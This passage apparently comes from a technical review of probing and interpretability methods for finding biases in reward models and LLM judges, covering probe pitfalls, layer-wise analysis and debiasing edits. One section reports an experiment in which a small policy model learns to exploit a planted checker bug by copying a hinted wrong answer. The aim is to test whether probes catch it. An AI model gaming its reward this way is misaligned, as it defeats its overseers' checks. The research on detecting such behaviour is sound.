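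Here the hidden state did supply useful information beyond the score, probably about how familiar a response is to the reward model, which needn't have anything to do with bias. Huo and colleagues also treat a short distance to the harmlessness clusters, for example, as a sign that the score relies on harmlessness. That doesn't follow, because the distance depends on every direction in the hidden state, including those that have no effect on the score.

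### Probes in a general language model

The largest reported advantage for probes comes from *JudgeBreak*, a 2026 benchmark in which the task is to pick the better of two texts. Its 95 evaluation settings include creative writing, summarisation, safety and ten languages. Linear probes on Qwen3-32B averaged 78.1% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the best reward model or for GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model used as a judge without examples.

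Qwen3-32B is a general language model, so this comparison is between its hidden state and the scores of other models. The researchers also trained the probes on labels from the setting where they tested them, whereas the reward models had learned from other people's preferences about other texts. This gives the probes an advantage in predicting what a particular group of experts likes.

The creative-writing results show how much those labels can matter. On texts rated by experts, the probes reached 96% accuracy, while reward models preferred the better text only 11% to 15% of the time, across all 14 dimensions of quality. *JudgeBreak* presents this as a gap of about 80 points, but the scores contained most of the distinction that the probes found, in reverse. Anyone with a few labelled pairs could notice the reversal, change the sign of the score and get 85% to 89% right. The reversal is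 still a serious fault for developers who use the reward model as it is.

The researchers also used labels to choose each probe's layer. Choosing it by cross-validation improved accuracy by 8 points on average, as much as the probes' entire lead. When the researchers used DSPy to optimise the GPT-5.4 judge's prompt, the judge narrowed the gap on some tasks. Where annotators disagreed about quality, no method did much better than chance. The best accuracy on two such sets was 57%, so using hidden states did not solve the problem of inconsistent labels.

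The probes did better in only 43 of the 95 settings, which suggests that large gains in some settings account for much of the average. Their success doesn't identify any particular bias either. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) fits probes for overall preference to frozen reward models and notes that its probes don't separate the contributions of verbosity, refusals and other attributes.

Maiya, Liu and colleagues, in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, come closer to a like-for-like comparison. They asked language models to judge pairs of texts and compared the written verdicts with probes on hidden states. The probes were more accurate across four model families and six datasets. Some of them used no preference labels, so labels can't account for the whole advantage. The result concerns language models that write out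 a verdict, which depends on the prompt's wording in a way that a standard reward model's score doesn't.

Language-model judges also provide some evidence about specific biases. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined seven judges and seven types of bias. Biased inputs shifted the judges' hidden states along a few directions, which differed between types of bias. Knowing the type could help diagnose an unexpected score, since an inflated score alone doesn't show whether length or flattery raised it. Xu and colleagues present hidden-state analysis as a complement to measuring changes in the score.

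### When the output already gives the answer

A 2026 experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B found no practical advantage for a probe. Qwen was the policy, the language model being trained. Instead of a reward model, a program checked its answers to arithmetic problems and gave the reward.

The experimenter planted a bug in the checker so that it also accepted the answer obtained by treating every minus sign as a plus. At first, the model never gave that wrong answer, so reinforcement learning had nothing to reinforce. The experimenter then put the wrong answer in the prompt as a hint, added an example that copied the hint, and lengthened the problems to eight terms. Within about five training steps, the model was copying the hint every time, and its true accuracy had fallen from 64% to zero.

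The next step was to fit linear probes to the model's hidden states to tell copied answers from honest ones, with separate prompts for training and testing. The best probe had an AUC of 0.998, but much simpler methods came close or did better:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the hidden states of the generated text | AUC 0.998 |
| Size of the answer alone | AUC 0.98 |
| Probability the model gave to its own output | AUC 0.91 |
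| Checking whether the answer matches the hint | 100% accuracy |

The size of the answer works as a predictor because changing minus signs to plus signs usually makes the answer larger. The probe gave little early warning either, with an AUC of only 0.565 at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

The experimenter then tried to produce a subtler form of cheating by requiring at least four lines of working, correct or not. The model solved the problems honestly instead of writing plausible steps that ended in the hinted answer, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. So the experiment never tested a probe on cheating that would be hard to spot in the text.

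Results from one small model, one artificial task and single training runs can't show that probes are generally redundant. Checking for the hinted answer also required knowing what the cheating would look like, though so did labeling the probe's training data. A bias such as length is just as easy to check for, by counting words. A probe might be more useful for detecting misleading claims in persuasive answers, where no such simple check exists.

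### What a fair comparison requires

Both methods need the same held-out examples, which should come from prompts outside the probe's training set. If responses to one prompt appear in both the training and test sets, the probe can partly rely on identifying the prompt. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), a study of probes in language models, checks for this by running two kinds of cross-validation on the same data, one that keeps related examples together and one that splits examples at random.

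Both methods also need matched pairs, because a score that barely separates unrelated responses may separate matched ones almost perfectly. Testing the probe on matched pairs and the score on unrelated responses would give the probe an unfair advantage. For two responses to the same prompt, the proper comparison is between v·(h₁ − h₂) for the probe and w·(h₁ − h₂) for the score.

Unmatched data can hurt the probe just as badly. If only 30% of the responses labelled "biased" contained the bias and the rest looked like the unbiased ones, a perfect detector would have an AUC of just 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* tests probes on both fully counterfactual data and a 30% mixture.

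It is harder to give the probe and the score equal use of labels. A probe on the final hidden state could choose the reward head's own direction, w, so with enough labels and a suitable fitting method, the best probe does at least as well as the score. A narrow win for the probe is therefore unsurprising. With few labels, the probe may lose because it has to estimate thousands of weights. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), probes on small language models learned from a stronger judge's scores and then outperformed prompted small models. This is a good way to build a judge that takes little compute, but the probes had the advantage of learning from the stronger judge's scores.

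Researchers should therefore use the same labelled pairs for the score as for the probe. The pairs could show which sign of the score difference indicates the attribute and whether that sign changes between types of prompt. Researchers could also train a text-only classifier, such as one based on word counts, on the same labels. Measuring any remaining advantage for the probe at several numbers of labels would be more informative than reporting a single pair of accuracies.

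For a planted bias, researchers should also run the same tests on the clean reward model. If a probe detects confident wording with an AUC of 0.99 in both models, it is detecting the wording in the text, and the result isn't evidence of the planted preference. The score's average difference within pairs should be positive in the biased model and close to zero in the clean one. This comparison assumes that the two training sets differ only in the planted preference, which is hard to ensure. The probe would also need control labels to show how much it can fit by chance. The case for probes would be strongest if the planted bias changed the score only on prompts missing from the test set, but a difference between the two models' hidden states on the tested prompts still revealed the bias.

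## Where in the network do biases appear?

Most of the probes discussed so far, including those of Fein and colleagues, use the final hidden state, so they give no information about the 30 or so layers before it. Studies that compare layers reach seemingly conflicting conclusions, largely because they measured different things. Two of them place reward models' biases towards length and formatting in the first few layers, while another finds that the difference between two scores forms only near the end of the network.

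### Three meanings of "where"

Suppose a reward model has three layers and the head w = (2, 0), and the two responses in a counterfactual pair differ only in confident wording. Layer 1 records the wording in the second entry of the hidden state, making that entry 1 higher for the confident version. Layer 2 changes nothing. Layer 3 adds half of the second entry to the first. The difference between the two hidden states is (0, 1) after layers 1 and 2 and (0.5, 1) after layer 3. The confident version therefore scores 2 × 0.5 = 1 point higher.

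| Measurement | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a probe detect confident wording? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Difference between the responses along w | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Score difference that remains if the second entry is made equal at this point | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A probe succeeds from layer 1 onwards, but the score difference forms at layer 3. Editing the second entry at any point before layer 3 removes the bias. The same edit has no effect after layer 3, even though a probe still succeeds there.

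To find where an attribute can be decoded, researchers fit a probe at every layer or check how closely individual neurons follow the attribute. To see where the score difference between two responses forms, they multiply each layer's hidden state by the reward head's weight vector w, as if that layer were the last, and subtract one response's value from the other's. To find which components affect the score, they change the output of an attention block, a feed-forward block or a few neurons, then rerun the later layers and record the new score. They may set the output to zero, fix it at a typical value, or copy it from another response, which is called patching.

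The first two measurements can give different results in much of the network, because training fits w only to the last layer and earlier layers may hold the same information along other directions. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found this pattern in language models. Probes at layer 2 predicted preferences with a correlation of about 0.6, but the probes' directions were similar to one another only from about layer 26 onwards. A single vector that works well in late layers would therefore miss much of the information in early layers.

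### When the score difference forms

Nadaf made the second measurement on Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM, both of which have 32 layers. For each of about 695 pairs from RewardBench, he recorded the first layer at which the difference along w reached half its final value, as a fraction of the network's depth. The table gives averages and standard deviations across pairs.

| What the pairs test | Skywork: halfway depth | ArmoRM: halfway depth | ArmoRM: mean final difference |
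|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |

In Skywork, the difference typically reaches half its final size only around layer 29, regardless of what the pairs test. The calculation leaves out the normalisation step before the head, but Nadaf reports that applying it at every layer hardly changes the layers at which this halfway point occurs.

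Nadaf takes ArmoRM's earlier and more scattered halfway depths as a sign of its multi-objective design. But the halfway depth rises with the final difference in the last column, from correctness to verbosity, helpfulness and safety, so the early values may instead be noise. When the final difference is tiny, a chance fluctuation in an early layer can reach half of it. As with the cosines, the direction is also only an average over ArmoRM's objectives.

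These depths don't locate particular biases, because the two responses in a RewardBench pair differ in many ways. The verbosity row, for example, gives the depth at which the whole preference forms on pairs meant to test verbosity. Locating a length bias would require counterfactual pairs that differ only in length.

A network may settle its preference well before a late reading detects it. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, compared the two kinds of measurement in generative judges, which read two answers and write out which is better. They patched hidden states from a counterfactual run into each judge at ten depths and recorded the earliest depth at which the verdict reliably flipped. The median was 0.58 of the way through the network. They also applied the judge's own output layer to intermediate hidden states, the counterpart of multiplying by w, which recovered the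 verdict only at a depth of 0.91. Patching flipped the verdict at an earlier depth than the output layer recovered it in 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements.

Middle layers thus already contained enough information to decide the verdict, in a form that later layers could use but the output layer could not. The 0.58 figure is approximate because it rests on ten depths and few test items per judge. It also may not apply to reward models, because the decision formed at a depth of 0.9 to 1.0 when the judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric, which is closer to what a reward model does.

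### Which components change the score

A block's direct contribution to the score is its output multiplied by w. In both of Nadaf's reward models, the last layer's feed-forward block was among the ten largest contributors on at least 192 of 200 pairs in each category he tabulated. This could suggest that the preference arises in the last layers.

But Nadaf's swaps of block outputs between responses point to earlier layers. Their effects did not track these contributions (average rank correlations of −0.256 and −0.027). The swaps with the largest effects were in the first two layers on the Skywork helpfulness pair, and in attention blocks between a quarter and a half of the way through the network on the correctness pair.

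With so few pairs, the negative signs are probably due to chance. Mukherjee and Sitaram found a weak positive correlation, 0.31 across 41 judges and 0.32 for scalar reward models. (Their first estimate for reward models was about 0.97, but a check against a null case showed that it was an artefact.) Both results support Nadaf's conclusion that a block's direct contribution is a poor guide to its causal importance. In the judges, 82% of the effect behind a bias passed through later components instead of going straight to the output.

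A large effect from patching a whole early block is weak evidence that a bias arises there. Swapping the output of Skywork's first feed-forward block changes the score by 30 points, while the two responses in a helpfulness pair differ by 6.4 points on average. Swapping the entire hidden state would change the score by exactly the gap between the two responses, so a much larger change suggests that the swap garbled the model's representation of the text. Nadaf copies outputs position by position, so the tenth token of one response receives the output computed for the tenth token of the other. A large effect in an early layer then shows that later layers depend on that layer, which would be true for almost any property of the text.

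Narrower edits are more informative. Mukherjee and Sitaram ranked the judges' attention heads, the parallel units within an attention block, by how much they contribute to position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. Switching off the top-ranked heads reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Switching off heads chosen on one benchmark reduced it by 51% on others. A standard reward model reads one response at a time, so it can't have this bias, but the experiment shows that a bias can depend heavily on a few components.

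Removing a direction from the judges' hidden states changed their measured length bias from 0.41 to −0.11 but did not improve their agreement with human labels.

### Neurons that follow length and formatting

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) looked for individual neurons tied to five attributes of a response: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text, and overlap (the share of its tokens that also occur in the prompt). They computed the rank correlation between each attribute and each neuron's activation at the last token on 500 examples from RewardBench. For each attribute, they treated the neurons with the most positive and most negative correlations as specific to that bias.

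The tests covered two reward models, GRM with 26 layers and FsfairX with 32. For each bias, the 500 neurons at either extreme were mostly in early layers, except those for overlap in FsfairX. The neurons for length were mostly in the projections that compute attention queries, which determine what a token attends to. For the other attributes, many were in the up and gate projections, the first step of a feed-forward block.

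This measures how well an attribute can be decoded from each neuron alone. It can't detect an attribute that many neurons encode jointly, each with a weak correlation, as may well happen in later layers. Finding few strongly correlated neurons in late layers therefore doesn't show that the attribute has disappeared from the hidden state there.

To test whether the neurons affect the score, Shinoda and colleagues fixed each one at its median, so that it no longer varied between responses. They chose the number of neurons by a search on the same 500 examples, which led to 21,500 in GRM (1.7% of the total) and 1,900 in FsfairX (less than 0.1%). The effects on accuracy were small and mixed:

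| Test pairs | GRM: before, after | FsfairX: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| All of RewardBench | 89.0%, 89.1% | 86.7%, 86.8% |
| Better response is shorter | 89.3%, 89.4% | 77.9%, 78.0% |
| Better response has fewer paragraphs | 90.7%, 89.6% | 75.6%, 74.9% |
| RM-Bench Hard | 45.7%, 47.6% | 49.8%, 49.0% |

The neuron edit barely changed FsfairX's accuracy on pairs where the better response is shorter, even though the model had a length effect to remove. A plain length penalty raised that accuracy from 77.9% to 85.1%.

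Editing GRM had clearer effects when the reward model chose responses for further training. The share of pairs in which the chosen response had more exclamation marks fell from 67.6% to 61.9%, and the share in which it was longer fell from 54.9% to 51.7%. For FsfairX, both shares rose slightly. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the results differ because they edited fewer neurons in FsfairX.

Language models trained on the edited reward models' choices had higher length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval in all four combinations of language model and reward model. The largest gain was for Llama 3 8B with GRM, from 37.5% to 41.9%. Its answers were about as long as before, so the gain doesn't seem to come from shorter answers. The researchers edited all the selected neurons at once, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the early ones matter more than the late ones.

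### Sparse features for Markdown

A sparse autoencoder splits a hidden state into a few learned features that each tend to respond to one recognisable property of the text. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), an early application to reward models, examined six layers of a 7-billion-parameter model built on GPT-J, an older language model. Removing features for phrases such as "I don't know" and "You're right" changed the reward, but usually explained only part of the difference between two responses' rewards. The autoencoders for later layers worked poorly.

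*SAFER* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find safety-related features in a reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds such an autoencoder into the reward model itself, so that each score traces back to a few features.

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used autoencoders to locate and reduce a preference for Markdown formatting in six reward models, all built on Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 formatted answers and a version of each without the markup. The researchers compared each autoencoder feature's average activation over the tokens of the two versions and favoured features that rose strongly and consistently with Markdown. They then set the ten top-ranked features to zero and passed the rebuilt hidden states to the next layer.

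Most of the 100 highest-ranked features were in layers 1 to 3, including one in layer 3 that responds to the asterisks that mark bold text. But the search covered only layers 0 to 9, the first third of the network. The researchers excluded later layers because the autoencoders came from the original language model and could not rebuild the reward models' hidden states well there. Formatting features cluster near the start of the layers searched, but the number in later layers is unknown.

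The edit is better evidence than the neuron counts that early layers matter, because it changed the scores in the expected direction. RM-Bench contains pairs in which the better response has the more elaborate style (Easy), the same style (Normal) or the plainer style (Hard). Averaged over the six reward models, accuracy changed as follows:

| Split | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88.1% | 83.0% | −5.1 |
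| Normal | 74.2% | 73.1% | −1.0 |
| Hard | 46.2% | 53.5% | +7.3 |

A reward model unaffected by style would do about equally well on Easy and Hard. The gap between them shrank from 41.9 points to 29.5, so most of it remained. Length may explain much of the remaining gap. In Shinoda and colleagues' experiments, a correction based only on length took FsfairX from 88% to 60% on Easy and from 50% to 80% on Hard, an overcorrection that left it doing better on Hard than on Easy.

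Sun and colleagues also applied the features they had found in a Skywork model to the other five reward models, and accuracy on Hard rose in all five. In the Tulu model, it rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but accuracy on Easy fell from 91.9% to 54.2%, so the edit had made the model prefer plain style instead of elaborate style. The reward models seem to encode formatting in similar ways, which is unsurprising given their common origin, but to differ in how strongly later layers respond to it. In a reward model built on Gemma, with a different set of autoencoders, accuracy rose by 5.7 points on Hard and fell by 4.3 on Easy.

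The paper's claim that effective debiasing requires sparse features is less convincing. It rests on a comparison in which the researchers subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain hidden states at each layer. This reduced overall accuracy to between 48% and 60%. Unlike null-space projection, the method subtracts the same vector from every response, whether or not it contains Markdown. Just before the head, this would leave all score differences unchanged, and in earlier layers it shifts plain responses as much as formatted ones. Fein and colleagues reduced several biases with little loss of accuracy by using projections at the final layer, without sparse features.

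### A harmlessness bias in chat models

The clearest layer-by-layer evidence for a bias that depends on meaning comes from chat models, not reward models. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) gave them a user message in which a coin flip decides between a harmless and a harmful task. The message stops just before the outcome. A neutral model would assign heads and tails equal probability, but Qwen 2.5 14B assigned about 83% to the outcome that led to the harmless task, and Llama 3.1 8B assigned it about 54%.

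Nguyen then used the logit lens, the technique that Nadaf adapted to reward models. It applies the model's final normalisation and output layer to the hidden state at every layer, which gives the probabilities of heads and tails as if that layer were the last. In all three models, the bias was close to zero through the first half of the network. It began to grow around the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, but only in the last quarter of the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. Fine-tuning the Qwen models on harmful advice weakened the bias, but only in the last few layers.

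The task probably causes part of this delay. A preference for harmless tasks can't favour the word "heads" until the network has computed which task heads would lead to. A probe might find a distinction between harmless and harmful tasks much earlier. The measurement also concerns next-word prediction, and a reward model might turn the same distinction into a score at a different depth.

### One depth or several?

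Studies have located surface biases in early layers and abstract ones in late layers, but they used different methods for each. The early locations come from finding neurons and features that track an attribute, and the late ones from applying the output layer or the reward head to intermediate hidden states. The difference in depth could therefore be due to either the kind of bias or the method.

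Nadaf's measurements come closest to using one method for both biases and intended qualities. In Skywork, the score difference forms no earlier on pairs that test verbosity (depth 0.93) than on those that test safety (0.90) or correctness (0.91). This is weak evidence that the score difference forms at a similar late depth for all three in that model, because the pairs don't isolate any attribute.

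Decodability probably varies with the kind of bias. An asterisk is visible in a single token, overlap requires comparing the response with the prompt, and sycophancy depends on whether the user's belief is true. FsfairX's overlap neurons sit later in the network, which fits this order, but GRM's are mostly in early layers, like the other bias neurons.

A proper test would use one reward model and two sets of counterfactual pairs, one for bold text and one for agreement with a false belief, and take all three measurements at every layer. If the two biases differ only in how early the network can recognise the attribute, the probe for bold text should succeed several layers before the probe for agreement, while the differences along w should emerge at about the same depth for both.

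## When does a successful probe mislead?

That test would need a separate probe at every layer. A probe can score well without detecting the attribute it is meant to detect, most easily when the hidden state has more dimensions than the researcher has examples.

### More dimensions than examples

A linear probe on a hidden state with 4,096 entries has 4,097 adjustable numbers, one weight per entry and a constant. Fitting 1,000 labelled responses exactly means solving 1,000 equations of the form v·h + c = y, where y is 1 for responses with the attribute and −1 for the rest. Because there are more unknowns than equations, a solution exists for any labels, provided the points are in general position (no exact coincidences, such as three points on one line). A researcher could label the responses by flipping a coin and still get 100% accuracy on the training data. Collecting more responses helps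 only slowly, since even with 8,194 of them, a linear probe could classify every response correctly under half of all possible labellings.

A difference-of-means probe has the same weakness, although it needs no fitting. Suppose the labels are coin flips and every entry of the hidden state is independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The averages of two groups of 500 responses then differ by chance in every entry, with a variance of 1/500 + 1/500 = 0.004. Over 4,096 entries, these differences add up to a distance of √(4,096 × 0.004), or about 4 standard deviations. The probe's AUC is 0.998 on its training data and 0.5 on new responses.

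In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li measured this effect on 300 artificial examples with 768 entries each and no true difference between the groups. The plain estimate of the separation was 3.24 standard deviations, close to the 3.2 that the same formula gives. Combining estimates from two separate halves of the data reduced this to 0.50. Real hidden states vary mostly along far fewer directions than they have entries, so the inflation is usually smaller but doesn't vanish. In one experiment with language models, where 70% of the sentences had random labels, the probes still separated their training sentences almost perfectly, but their AUC on held-out sentences was only about 0.7.

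Testing on new prompts exposes this kind of memorisation, and regularisation reduces it. Regularisation adds a penalty to the fitting loss, usually proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so the probe no longer uses large weights just to get a few odd examples right. The researcher must choose the penalty's size without looking at the test data. All responses to a prompt should also go on the same side of the split between training and test data. Hai and Li found that ignoring this rule raised the AUC by at most 0.011. Unlike ordinary preference data, however, their data paired every sentence context with both labels, so recognising a context did not help predict the label.

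### Control labels and selectivity

Held-out data doesn't rule out memorisation if the same items keep recurring. A probe for parts of speech will meet the word "dog" in both training and test sentences, and it can succeed by remembering that "dog" is a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, therefore gave each word a random label, used that label wherever the word appeared, and trained a second probe on the result. This control task has a rule that carries over to the test sentences, but the rule has no linguistic content. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

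selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

Suppose an auditor trains a hedging probe on responses that each start with one of 40 phrases, 20 of them hedged, and gets 95% accuracy. The auditor then assigns each phrase a label by coin flip and trains a control probe on those labels. If the control probe reaches 93%, selectivity is 2 percentage points, and the original probe may have done little more than memorize the 40 phrases. Memorization would look much less likely if the control reached only 55%. Flipping a coin for each response instead would be a poor control, because the labels would follow no rule that carries over to held-out responses, and any probe would score about 50% on them.

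Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is one reason to keep probes linear.

The control has to match the shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes hidden states from a language model's written reasoning to predict whether patching them into another run will help that run recover the answer. Patching succeeds more often with states from early positions, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control probes learned from labels shuffled among states at the same position, which leaves position as informative as before. The real probes' AUC was higher than the control probes' by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. When researchers probe a reward model for hedging, hedged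 responses may be longer than direct ones, so the matching control would shuffle the hedging labels among responses of similar length.

Control probes also help when comparing layers. *Refit the Probe* (2026) repeats the shuffle ten times at every layer of small models that track the state of a sequence. On one task, the control accuracies averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%, with no pattern across layers, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%.

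Low selectivity is harder to interpret than high selectivity. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that probes a language model through a prompt reached 74.5% accuracy on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real ones. This small gap made it the least selective method in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite. The likely reason is that hidden states encode which word is present, which also helps in predicting random labels, so the probe's own learning doesn't fully explain its success on them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore treats low selectivity as inconclusive.

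Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measure how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. Without the hidden states, sending 1,000 labels split evenly between two classes takes 1,000 bits. A probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule saves fewer of those bits than one that learns a simple rule from few examples, even if both end up equally accurate.

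### A phrase or the uncertainty behind it

High selectivity doesn't show that a probe detects the attribute in its name. If every hedged training response contains "I'm not entirely sure" and no direct one does, a detector for that phrase will pass on held-out prompts and fail on shuffled labels, exactly as a detector for uncertainty would. The training data covers only two of the four combinations below:

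| | Expresses uncertainty | Expresses no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the phrase | "I'm not entirely sure, but I think it was 1912." | "I'm not entirely sure why people dispute this. It was 1912." |
| Lacks the phrase | "It may have been 1912." | "It was 1912." |

The other two combinations tell the explanations apart. A phrase detector gives a high reading for the top right sentence and a low one for the bottom left, while an uncertainty detector does the reverse. An auditor can have a language model write hundreds of such paraphrases, but must check that they don't all reuse the same few words.

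Another test is to apply the probe, without refitting it, to a dataset from a different source. Fein and colleagues ran a similar test on RewardBench2. When they removed their hedging direction, the reward models shifted towards responses rated as more uncertain. This suggests the direction covers more than one sentence opening, but the difference in ratings was modest, and natural responses may contain similar phrases. If the direction had failed to transfer, the result would also have been ambiguous, because the model could encode uncertainty along different directions for different kinds of question.

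A text-only baseline helps to interpret both tests. The auditor trains a classifier on word counts from the same labelled responses, then tests it on the same paraphrases and new dataset. If this classifier fails and the probe still works, the probe is using information in the hidden state that is more general than vocabulary. If both work, the new examples probably share words with the old ones.

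A phrase detector can still be useful. If the reward head also reacts to the phrase, projecting out the detector's direction would correct the score for responses that contain it. But the penalty on other expressions of doubt would remain, and the auditor would wrongly believe the whole problem was fixed.

### How much evidence the examples carry

Probe results also depend on how many of the examples show their label. Hai and Li worked out this dependence and tested it on four sizes of GPT-2, on BERT-base and on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which are language models, not reward models. The labels describe the person a sentence mentions: man or woman, White or Black, Christian or Muslim, young or elderly. Their "bias probes" therefore measure an encoded attribute, not a learned bias.

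Let m be the share of sentences that contain a marker such as "woman". The remaining sentences say "person" and get a random label. Let s be the distance between the averages of the two marked groups along the best direction, in standard deviations within a group. Hai and Li assume that hidden states scatter normally and that the neutral sentences lie halfway between the groups. The highest AUC that any probe can reach is then

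AUC = m²·Φ(s/√2) + 2m(1 − m)·Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − m)²/2.

The AUC compares one random sentence from each class, and each term of the formula covers one case. For gender in the smallest GPT-2, s was 10.4. With m = 0.3, the calculation is:

| Sentences with a marker | How often this occurs | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 9% | about 1 |
| One | 42% | about 1 |
| Neither | 49% | 0.5 |

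This gives 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245 = 0.755. The measured AUC, with 300 sentences, was lower, at 0.699, because the formula assumes the best direction is known, whereas a real probe has to estimate it. Over all 24 combinations of model and attribute, the AUC ranged from 0.67 to 0.73. When every sentence had a marker, the AUC was 1.000 in all 24, even though s varied from 8 to 40. An AUC of 1.000 therefore can't show which model separates the groups more widely.

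The formula predicted the AUC at nine values of m with a median error of 0.015, but this is weaker support for the theory than it appears. When s exceeds about 6.6, it hardly affects the result, and the formula reduces to ½ + m(2 − m)/2. The close fit then mainly confirms that random labels are unpredictable. A plain list of the marker words would also reach an AUC of 0.755, higher than all 24 probes, without using hidden states.

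The theory is most useful for judging null results. Suppose an auditor has labels for whether responses sound confident or hedged, but only 20% of the responses contain wording that shows either, and the annotators guessed the rest. If the hidden states separate the two groups only weakly, with s = 0.5, the best possible AUC is 0.528. In a test on 100 held-out responses, half from each class, the AUC of a useless probe has a standard deviation of about 1/√(3 × 100) = 0.058, so a result has to exceed 0.595 to be significant at the 5% level. The auditor would miss the signal about seven times in eight, and would need roughly 2,600 held-out responses to find it four times in five. With fewer responses, a null result means the test was too weak and doesn't show that the attribute is absent.

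These figures are optimistic, since they again assume that the probe uses the best direction. On artificial data, trained probes needed a marked share 2 to 2.5 times as high as the theory's threshold. More flexible probes didn't help. On the language models' hidden states, a small neural network's median AUC was 0.015 below the linear probe's, and a kernel classifier's was 0.068 below.

Hai and Li also tested for wording artefacts. When a language model paraphrased the sentences, the AUC stayed between 0.984 and 1.000, but s fell by about half. They kept only paraphrases that preserved the marker word, so the test shows that the probes didn't depend on the sentence templates, but not whether the probes detected anything beyond the markers.

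A transfer test suggests that gender probes detected more than explicit gender markers. Hai and Li trained probes only on gender-marked sentences, then applied them to neutral sentences about people's occupations. The probes gave readings closer to "woman" for occupations that mostly women hold, with AUCs from 0.69 to 0.87. Each occupation appeared equally often with both genders in the probes' training data, so the probes couldn't have learned this association from the labels. The 160 test sentences cover only 16 occupations, so the estimates are less certain than the number of sentences implies.

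They then trained new probes on these neutral sentences, with each occupation's stereotype as the label. The AUC was 1.000 in every model, and they conclude that the stereotype is fully encoded. But their cross-validation keeps together only sentences that share both an occupation and a sentence frame, so the same occupation can appear in training in one frame and in the test set in another. If they split the data this way here too, a probe could get a perfect score by memorising 16 occupations. Control labels would test for this, because such a probe would probably do just as well if each occupation's label were assigned at random.

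### The 19 heads of ArmoRM

ArmoRM, one of the two reward models in which Nadaf measured concept directions, gives 19 named scores before it combines them into one. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) started from an existing Bradley–Terry reward model built on Llama 3 8B and froze its transformer. They then used linear regression to predict ratings of attributes such as helpfulness, honesty and verbosity from h, the final hidden state at the last token of each response. They call this "linear probing". Each score is therefore wᵢ·h plus a constant. A small network uses the prompt's hidden state to set the weight of each score.

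A 2026 audit tested whether each head measures what it is named for. The auditor used 1,600 responses from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. For each head, a logistic classifier predicted from the final hidden state whether the head's output was above its median. Accuracy ranged from 73.8% to 92.3%, which the auditor took as a sign that the model had learned something real for every head.

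The classifiers were bound to succeed, because "above the median" means that wᵢ·h exceeds some constant, which is a linear rule on the same hidden state the classifiers used. A linear classifier could learn that rule for any weights, including random ones. Accuracy stayed below 100% largely because the auditor had first compressed the 4,096 entries to the 50 directions along which the hidden states varied most, which kept 79.8% of the variance. For a head with random weights, the compressed state would typically preserve about 80% of the variation in its output. If the values are roughly normal, the best classifier for that head would be right 1 − arccos(√0.80)/π of the time, or about 85%, which is in the middle of the audit's range. The auditor acknowledges that this test concerns the heads' outputs and not the concepts in their names.

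Evidence about what a head's score means has to come from labels that the heads didn't produce. The auditor checked how often each head gave the higher score to the response that people preferred. The auditor reported that only one of the 19 heads was valid on hh-rlhf, compared with 17 on RewardBench and 18 on HelpSteer2, which has separate human ratings for five attributes. The last column below uses HelpSteer2 pairs that differ by at least two points in the named attribute and by at most one point in each of the other four.

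| Head | hh-rlhf | HelpSteer2, general pairs | HelpSteer2, targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9% | 65.2% | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 44.5% | 64.3% | 64.5% |
| Coherence | 46.9% | 63.7% | 67.1% |
| Complexity | 38.0% | 60.5% | 85.7% |
| Verbosity | 39.0% | 57.8% | 95.0% |

The contrast between one head and 18 is exaggerated. The auditor describes the single success on hh-rlhf as the only head above chance, but the stated threshold was 65%. With 800 pairs, any accuracy above about 53.5% is significantly better than chance, and at least three more heads exceed that, at 56.8%, 59.9% and 61.3%. On the general HelpSteer2 pairs, four of the five heads in the table score below 65%, so the auditor must have applied a looser rule there.

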